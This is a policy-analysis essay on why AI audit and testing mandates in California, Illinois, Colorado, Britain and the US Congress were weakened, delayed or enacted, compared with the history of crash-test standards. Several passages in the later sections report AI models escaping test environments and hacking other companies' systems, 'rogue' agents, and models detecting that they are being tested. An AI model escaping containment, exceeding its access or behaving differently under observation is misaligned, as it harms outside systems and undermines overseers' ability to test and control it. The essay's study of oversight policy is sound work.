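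Weak evaluation science is a poor explanation for the change to SB 53, because an auditor can report whether a developer followed its own protocol without knowing whether the tests in it are valid. Suppose the protocol says the developer will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and a named executive will approve the results before release. The auditor can ask for the test records, the date and the signature.

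Some of the other audits would have been harder. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, so an auditor would have had to judge how the chatbot was likely to behave in conversations that nobody had seen. A science gap could have been an obstacle there. But the audit requirement disappeared from bills with easy audits as well as from those with hard ones, which suggests that the difficulty of the tests did not decide whether it survived. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 after the requirement had been removed, so the difficulty of the audit was not the reason for his veto. He said he feared that the bill would in effect ban children from using chatbots.

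In New York, the bill that Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in March 2025 required a yearly outside audit. The version the legislature passed in June only required developers to review their own protocols. New York's committees do not publish detailed analyses of each version as California's do, so it is harder to say why the audit requirement was dropped. The critics whom Salib answered had mentioned a possible shortage of auditors, which is a capacity gap, but only as one complaint among several.

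### The privacy committee's explanation

In July 2026, the California Assembly's privacy committee observed that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in the state, "despite numerous attempts". It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a robust framework, rather than a lack of interest in audits. Such a framework would determine who could conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply, and how to ensure that auditors were competent, independent and accountable.

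The committee based this conclusion on a single letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors. The groups said it was more important for auditors to be independent professionals with recognised standards and credentials than to be outsiders. They called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", and said it lacked audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work.

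The letter mostly describes a lack of standards, along with a shortage of auditors. It does not say that nobody could devise a valid test. If the letter is right, the remedy is to set up institutions. A professional body could write rules on independence and evidence without any advance in evaluation science, and training could produce more auditors.

However, the letter is weak evidence of why five bills lost or failed to gain an audit requirement. Its writers had an interest in keeping audits out of the law, and they were writing about a different bill. It cannot show what persuaded the legislators who amended SB 53 or SB 243. A statement made at the time by one of those legislators that the audits should wait for professional standards would be much stronger evidence. The committee called the letter only "a possible explanation". Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 1405, so the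 committee had its own reason to favour an explanation that identified a problem her bill would help to solve.

People with the opposite interest confirm part of the letter. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. The shortage of standards was therefore real, but these statements don't show whether it influenced the amendments.

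The industry groups complained that auditors lacked rules, but they also opposed AB 1405, which would have set rules on auditors' independence and conduct. If the missing rules had been their main objection, the bill should have won over at least some of them. TechNet also opposed SB 813, which proposed a state commission to write audit standards, because it would add to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber said it would oppose SB 813 unless the legislature amended it, arguing that seven commissioners could not have expertise in every industry that uses AI.

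In the earlier table of causes, opponents raising a new objection when a remedy arrives is listed as a sign that weak measurement was only a stated reason. A more charitable reading is that TechNet was at least consistent about who should write the standards, since in 2025 it had already asked California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Those bodies are slow, however. The Chamber itself said that they bring together thousands of experts "over many years", and the European experience suggests that this is accurate.

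Anthropic, a large AI developer, came to support compulsory outside testing without waiting for standards. In 2024 it told policymakers that legislation would probably require third-party tests one day, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, with power to block a release, because he thought the dangers were now "clearly here". The committee's analysis quotes both statements. Anthropic proposed that developers should have to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, while government developed standards for evaluators and helped to fund them. The proposal would not postpone the developers' duty until those standards were finished.

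Two chatbot bills then before the legislature, AB 2023 and SB 1119, similarly required the Attorney General to adopt professional standards for auditors and companies to submit to a yearly audit. Legislators who thought the missing standards were the problem therefore had a model for supplying them while keeping the audit requirement.

### What California enacted instead

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of assessment by *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private assessors that the state designates as having shown expertise in AI risk. The law does not require any developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

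In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended his bill SB 813 to propose that private organisations certify AI systems. People injured by a certified system could not have recovered damages unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, and that the Attorney General might lack the staff and technical knowledge to supervise them. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers.

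The committee also argued that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex AI system. This weakness was an argument for keeping a stricter rule, because a certificate that cannot establish that a system is safe should not take away an injured person's right to sue. McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut, and later versions dropped that too. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

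By July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write the standards. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) is considerably weaker.

| | Version before the committee in July 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | A new seven-member commission | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Audit standards | The commission writes minimum and advanced standards | Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods |
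| What an IVO must be able to do | Verify that a system has reached, and will keep, an appropriate level of risk | Assess a system's risks and identify the metrics behind the assessment |
| Duty to hire an IVO | None in the bill | None, as the law expressly states |
| Deadline | Commission in place by 1 July 2027, with no date for its standards | Rules for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028 |

The committee had said that California lacked rules both on who may audit and on what standards they must apply. The enacted law addresses who may audit but leaves most of the standards to the auditors. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides whom to designate, but it does not have to choose a standard. Two IVOs could therefore assess the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions. For example, the law would let them give the model different token budgets.

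Weak evaluation science may have influenced this change. Under the July version, an IVO would have had to verify that a system's risk was appropriate and would stay so. This is close to the kind of judgement that Bengio and colleagues say nobody has an established way to validate. The final version requires an assessment and an explanation of the method. A legislature would make that change if it distrusted the tests but still wanted people to use and improve them. But removing the commission also addressed the Chamber's complaint about giving seven people so much authority, so lobbying could explain the change equally well.

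Letting assessors compete has some merit. A fixed state standard might soon be out of date, whereas IVOs must send the legislature yearly summaries of their methods, and working groups of company engineers and safety experts must report their findings. But participation is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad assessment can decline it, so the systems that IVOs examine may be safer than those they never see.

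AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the Act covers. They must meet independence standards, and the public will be able to report misconduct.

The registry needs no AI tests, so poor tests cannot explain why legislators delayed its start date or relaxed the rules on conflicts of interest. The bill passed the Assembly in June 2025, and a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Earlier versions set a start date of 1 January 2027, one year after a bill signed in 2025 would normally take effect. The enacted version allows two years from its effective date. The earlier text also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an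 audit. The final text, as CalMatters summarises it, only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Independence is a problem in this market. SB 813 lets the company being assessed pay the IVO as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in".

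The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as a voluntary, flexible framework. Within weeks Newsom was considering a stricter approach. In September he asked experts whether California should place evaluators inside the leading companies and define an adequate audit. Their recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking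 office.

These are recommendations, and legislators could still remove the compulsory tests, as they have removed audits before. When Newsom changed position and released the plan, California had no designated IVOs and no registry of auditors. Evaluation science had not advanced greatly since September, but the political pressure had changed. Newsroom America says the announcement followed dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The lack of an audit framework evidently did not stop the governor from backing a mandate once the danger seemed pressing enough.

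### Illinois requires the audits

Illinois had already made audits compulsory through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law largely copies California's SB 53 but adds a requirement that developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

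According to California's privacy committee, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any important departures from it, and assess the company's internal controls. In the report, the auditor must also explain its methods and how it manages conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

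The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The industry groups' letter was right that there is no generally accepted standard for judging whether a frontier developer's safety tests are good enough. American accountants do use the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", but for their rules on auditing financial statements, which cover matters such as independence, evidence and record-keeping. They also have standards for checking whether an organisation has complied with a law or a contract. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization added requirements for bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

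Illinois can probably manage without one at first, because its auditors mainly check whether a company complied with the law and its own framework. The capacity gap is also smaller than it would be for AI in general, because few developers earn more than $500 million a year. The state therefore needs a few competent audit teams rather than a whole profession.

However, a company can pass the audit with a poor safety test. If the company promises a weak test for biological risks in its framework and then runs that test, the auditor may correctly report compliance. Members of the public who read the summary could easily mistake compliance for a finding that the model is safe. Better evaluation science would make the Illinois audit more useful, but the legislature did not need to wait for it before requiring the audit.

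Neither the committee's analysis nor StateScoop's report explains why the audits start in 2028. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, so one plausible reason is that auditors need a year of records to examine. The gap also gives audit firms time to hire specialists. The 2028 date would be a deferral only if a previous draft had set an earlier one.

Illinois is the best evidence that the quality of AI testing did not by itself decide the outcome in California. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement closely resembling the one dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. Only weeks later, the Californian committee wrote that there was still no robust framework for auditors. Both states had the same tests available and much the same shortage of standards. The support of two leading developers may help explain why Illinois acted, though the states also differ in their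 politics and in how many AI companies they risk losing.

### Colorado postponed a law without an audit requirement

Colorado delayed its AI Act even though the Act does not require companies to hire an outside auditor. The Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending and housing. Companies must assess the effects of their systems, tell people when AI is involved in a decision, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

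Colorado's law was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to the end of June 2026. This is a clear deferral, because the state had already enacted the earlier date. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote in March that Colorado had struggled with the "practical complexities of implementation" and had convened a new task force to rewrite parts of the law.

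The main public arguments were about the burden on the industry, a patchwork of different state laws, and liability, though measurement could also have been one of those complexities, since a company that must prevent discrimination has to decide how to detect it. Polis had worried about the first two from the start. In 2025 legislators could not agree on how to divide liability between companies that build AI systems and companies that use them, and they postponed the whole law when the talks failed. A perfect test for discrimination would not have settled that dispute. The postponement also covered the duty to tell people that AI was involved in a decision about them, which a company can carry out without testing anything.

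## Testing institutes and national legislation in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, before either country had a law on frontier models. Neither institute could order a company to do anything. Supporters hoped the institutes would find out what a good law should require. But a government can also cite its institute when asked why there is no law, and for the first few years it is hard to tell whether the institute is being used to prepare a law or to put one off.

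### How to tell preparation from substitution

If an institute is preparing the way for legislation, its methods should start to appear in bills, and lawmakers should give its tests legal force. A government that was really waiting for evidence would also say what it needed to know and legislate soon after learning it.

If an institute is taking the place of law, we would expect ministers to cite its voluntary agreements with companies as a reason not to legislate. We would also expect them to keep postponing the promised law even as the institute learns more, giving new reasons unrelated to testing.

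It is also possible that the institute has little effect on when a law passes. A parliament may legislate because an incident frightened its members, then use the institute's methods because they are convenient. That law would have passed at the same time without the institute.

### Britain's promised bill

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI white paper, Britain's Conservative government set out its conditions for legislating. It wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured. It would consider binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models only if existing safeguards proved inadequate and it had found targeted remedies that it doubted companies would adopt voluntarily. It would also have to believe that existing legal powers were not enough and that the new rules would not unduly harm innovation.

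Better testing could help with the first two conditions, but it could make the condition about voluntary action harder to meet. If companies cooperate with the institute and fix the faults it finds, ministers have less reason to compel them. A successful institute could therefore delay a law under the government's own criteria. That may be sensible while the cooperation lasts, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it matters most.

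Labour won the election that July after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and named no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and the institute independent of ministers. This is the best British evidence that the institute was preparing the way for legislation, because the planned law would have given legal force to the testing it already did.

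In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Ministers had still not published a bill by the end of 2025.

Knowledge of the risks grew over the same period. The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had got around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

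Weak measurement was probably not the decisive cause of the British delay after 2024, since neither alignment with Washington nor the dispute over copyright concerned the quality of tests. It may have been a real reason for the Conservatives' caution before then, but they never said how much understanding they would need before legislating, so nobody can show whether that condition was met.

When the government launched the institute, officials wrote that it was not a regulator and would not use its evaluations to declare any system "safe", because it was unclear whether available techniques could justify that verdict. The developer decides whether to release a model.

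A parliament could wait indefinitely for a test that certifies safety. But the institute's existing tests would support a narrower law. Parliament could require developers to give the institute access to models before release and to fix the faults it finds, without requiring anyone to certify that the fixed model is safe.

### The American institute and its change of name

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside NIST, an agency that specialises in measurement and does not regulate. The institute could publish guidance and test models with their developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2024 financial year, while the UK government had committed £100 million to the task force that became Britain's institute.

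In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used a law on defence production to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This process duty hardly depended on evaluation science, since companies had to disclose the tests they had run, whatever their quality. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without any change in evaluation science to prompt it.

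The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards were voluntary. CAISI continued to test models for skills that threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and still needed the companies' consent to do so.

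For about a year the institute looked like a substitute for legislation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government opposes state rules on frontier AI because it is concerned about overregulation and its effect on development. An administration with that concern can use a testing institute to show that it takes the risks seriously while leaving companies free to ignore the results.

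In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have established CAISI by law and had it write voluntary guidelines, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a voluntary federal testing programme in the same draft. A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have set up a similar centre at NIST within 60 days of enactment, with "security" in its name instead of "standards".

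Congress could have made the institute permanent without imposing duties on companies. But in July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of their plan, which included compulsory safety frameworks and audits. It gave the main powers to a new official in the Commerce Department. If the institute's work helped prepare for that bill, it did so mainly by developing knowledge that someone else would use.

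### The Hawley–Blumenthal plan to test first

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory at once and leave most of the regulation for later.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile groups. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress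 renewed it.

The bill's design suggests that the two senators thought the tests were not good enough to set a pass mark, and the fines suggest that they did not see poor tests as a reason to do nothing. The bill would reduce the government's ignorance by compelling companies to supply evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend. It also avoids an open-ended wait, because the plan is due on a fixed date whether or not the scientists feel ready.

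That date leaves a year, which is long enough to learn how to run an inspection programme and perhaps to settle a standards gap, but may be too short to find out whether a model behaves well when it detects no sign of being observed. The plan sent to Congress would then be based on whatever the department could test. The bill would not require Congress to adopt the plan, and if Congress declined, companies would submit to tests for seven years without officials being able to act on the results, unless another law gave them that power.

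### Three bills, before the standards exist

By December 2026 Congress had moved on to discussing bills that would let the government stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious ones: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The bills, none of which has passed, would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

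The three differ in what a developer would have to do while the tests remained unsettled.

| Bill | Who examines the model | Position while the tests are unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The developer follows and publishes its own safety framework; it may release a model unless the government intervenes |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The developer needs approval before release, so unresolved doubt can hold a model back |
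| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can halt a dangerous model almost at once; most other duties wait 18 months |

In the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the sponsors tried to legislate despite the gaps in testing. Large developers, those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, would have a year from enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an outsider to audit their compliance with it. They could do both without waiting for better tests, and the duty would apply even if the new office were late with its rules.

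The largest developers would also need an IVO, or licensed private assessor, to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an outcome duty, and it requires an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can reliably supply. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model should pass if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2%. An assessor who can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10% cannot tell whether the model passes.

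The sponsors delegated this difficulty. As in California, each would-be verifier must propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must then decide whether the plan is adequate. The official can revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete or if a model the verifier approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, though the penalty comes only after someone discovers the mistake.

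Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom sponsored California's bill on private verifiers, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that Congress should rely on competing verifiers and avoid setting detailed rules. Freedman's reasons were that "the technology is hard to measure" and that AI moves faster than any law. Fathom has an interest in a market for verifiers, but the statement shows that people who stress the difficulty of measuring AI do not always want to delay regulation.

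The bill's timetable may be its weaker point. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, verifiers and what counts as a substantial change to a model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office responsible for all this through a single line in the definitions. Until that office licensed a verifier, the largest developers would have no lawful one to hire, and Congress would have caused that capacity gap itself.

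The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about a proposed federal testing requirement, which would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new releases. It also questions the need to create a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI draft takes roughly this approach. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

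They call the draft's 18-month wait its biggest problem. The wait is not a deferral in the sense used earlier, since no previous version had an earlier date, and the government would need some time to write standards and recruit evaluators. But the draft seems to hold back duties that need little preparation along with those that need a lot. The emergency power is the exception, and its inclusion suggests that the sponsors thought officials could recognise an extreme danger before they could agree on how to grade ordinary ones.

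Some people in Washington think that standards have to come before regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has "no common measuring stick" comparable to the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. Without one, it argues, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them. It proposes that federal agencies publish a hazard scale within six months, so it treats the missing standard as a reason to act quickly. The argument goes too far, since an examiner can enforce a reporting duty without a scale, but it is right that a law cannot require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models until somebody has decided how to rank them.

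Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a larger federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards in a letter published by ARI (2026). None of these proposals presents the state of the tests as a reason for Congress not to act.

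Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House. The public record contains several explanations besides measurement for why Congress had not passed anything. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The June draft would have blocked certain state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it overrode so much state law, an objection that better tests would not have removed. Private negotiations may have involved other concerns, but on the public evidence weak measurement has affected the content of the American bills more than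 it has delayed them.

### The White House acts without settled tests

While Congress debated, President Trump signed an order in early June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews of advanced AI models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes the reviews mainly in terms of cyber defence. Under the order, companies could give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

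On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's approach official.

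These events suggest that governments can restrict AI before the science is ready. The administration took two models off the market for nearly three weeks without a published standard or an agreed pass mark. It already had a broad enough legal power and officials willing to use it.

In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests officials ran, if any, or what a developer would have to show to satisfy those officials. A government with strong powers and no settled tests may make unpredictable decisions instead of delaying, and a company with good contacts in Washington may do better than one with a safer model.

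The White House followed with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

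The auditors are thus supposed to be in place a month before the standards. This order makes some sense, because an auditor can use that month to read the company's records and learn how its teams work. In Europe, by contrast, lawmakers postponed duties because the standards were late. The comparison is limited because the accord is voluntary. A company that hires a weak auditor, or none, breaks a promise to the president but does not break the law, and an early deadline may be easier to set when missing it carries no fine.

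### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic has moved further than most companies on compulsory testing. In March 2024 it wanted governments, companies and universities to develop and try out a system of third-party tests, though it was not yet sure which tests would work. That summer it asked California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to act against a developer before any harm occurred.

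By October 2024, Anthropic was more urgent, calling on governments in *The Case for Targeted Regulation* to act within eighteen months. Part of its evidence came from SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, on which the best score it cited had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding tests that could block a release.

In some respects, the tests had become good enough to support a law. Testers were better at finding dangerous skills, and the rising scores were part of what alarmed people. But a binding regime also requires judging whether a model will behave safely, and the evidence on that had become harder to interpret because newer models more often detected that they were being tested. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk partly because it was less certain than before. Amodei's stated reason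 was that the dangers had arrived, and the company was still asking government to develop standards for evaluators. Greater perceived danger therefore explains the change better than improved tests do.

Lawmakers seem to have moved for the same reason. Bullock dates a marked shift among Trump administration officials to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented skill in cyberattacks. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cited researchers losing control of "rogue" agents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". None of them argued that the tests had become reliable, and an escape from a test environment suggests, if anything,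 that testing had gone wrong.

Anthropic's position became less clear in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have registered evaluators periodically examine frontier developers and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had promoted since June.

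Critics thought the draft bill was much weaker than that. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could correct these faults.

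Under the June proposal, developers would begin using evaluators while the government wrote standards for them. Without the work on standards, there is much less reason to start early. It makes sense to begin with rough tests if somebody has the job of replacing them, but the draft would have fixed in law the current state of a field that nobody considers mature.

It would also have put nearly all the burden of uncertainty on the government. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have had to consider the harm that a ban would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the court would not have been similarly instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

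The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it treats uncertain evidence differently. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and would then have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The government has the burden of proof under both texts, but the FRONTIER Act allows it to take a model off the market during the dispute, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model in use until the government wins. This difference matters more when the tests are weaker, because a case built on disputed evidence takes longer and is easier to lose.

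A high bar has a reasonable defence. Anthropic had just had two models taken away under an opaque process, and any company might want a judge between itself and an administration that acts without publishing its reasons. Hashim accepts that this experience probably explains the draft, and says it has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and the company said it would revise the bill.

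Anthropic may have come to want compulsory tests because it feared the technology, but that fear cannot explain why the company would make it so hard for a government to act on a bad result. A better explanation is that it feared the government, and perhaps stricter state laws.

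## Rules in other fields that came before or waited for measurement

The federal AI bills of 2026 would make developers prove things that nobody can yet measure well. American legislators made similar demands of carmakers in 1966 and 1970, and of drug companies in 1938 and 1962. Two other rules, on benzene in American workplaces and hormone-disrupting chemicals in Europe, had to wait because officials had not produced a number or a definition. The five histories show how long the missing measurements took and whether the rules followed.

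### Car safety and the crash-test dummy

In the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, the U.S. Congress ordered the government to set safety standards for new cars "in objective terms", without waiting for a good crash test. It gave officials less than five months to issue a first set of standards based on existing ones, and another year to improve them. An early standard required seat belts, which an inspector could check by looking inside the car.

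In the early 1970s, only about 20 to 30% of car occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used a lap belt with a shoulder strap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore decided that by August 1975 every new car must protect its occupants without their having to do anything, which in practice meant airbags. To comply, a company would have to crash its cars with dummies inside and show that the forces on the dummies stayed below set limits.

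NHTSA took its crash-test dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose members had written it to describe a research tool. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the force on the head, so two dummies could both meet it and give different results in the same crash. NHTSA admitted this but said the dummy was the best available. Regulators who adopt AI benchmarks that researchers wrote to track progress are in much the same position.

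The carmakers sued, and a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation et al., Respondents* (1972) that NHTSA could force companies to develop safety devices that did not yet exist, but could not also make them develop the instrument for testing those devices. The court said that an objective test had to give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance had to depend on instrument readings. NHTSA had promised not to penalise a company if differences between dummies explained a failed test. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would still have to judge whether the dummies were to blame. It ordered NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a better dummy.

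Judge Miller, dissenting in part, warned that the ruling would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely. In Miller's view, the law required only that the standard be measurable, and NHTSA could make the industry help develop the test.

The court required the dummy test to be *reliable*, meaning that repeated tests agree. It did not decide whether the test was *valid*, meaning that it measures the right thing, although the companies had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to a human body. A regulator can often fix poor reliability by writing a tighter specification, while establishing validity may take years of research.

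NHTSA told a senator that the dummy had become its principal focus after the ruling. It published a much more detailed specification in 1973, according to Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly's *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*. Staff now take apart several copies of each new dummy, check the parts against public drawings, and test the dummies repeatedly in the laboratory, on sleds and in cars. They check whether one dummy gives similar results each time, whether different copies give similar results, and whether the dummy moves as a person would. To test an artificial lower leg, for example, they struck legs from several manufacturers three times each and set the permitted range at 10% either side of the average response.

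NHTSA had a better dummy in 1973, about two years before the original date for full protection. The government then dropped the requirement in 1976, adopted a new one in 1977 and rescinded it in 1981. The Supreme Court found the rescission unlawful in 1983, and a revised rule began to apply to 1987 models. Judge Miller was right to expect a long delay, but poor dummies explain only a small part of it. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) recounts that Ford and General Motors had helped to develop airbags, then opposed rules requiring them until airbags proved popular with buyers in the early 1990s. Albaum once worked for an insurer that supported the rules and does not claim to be neutral.

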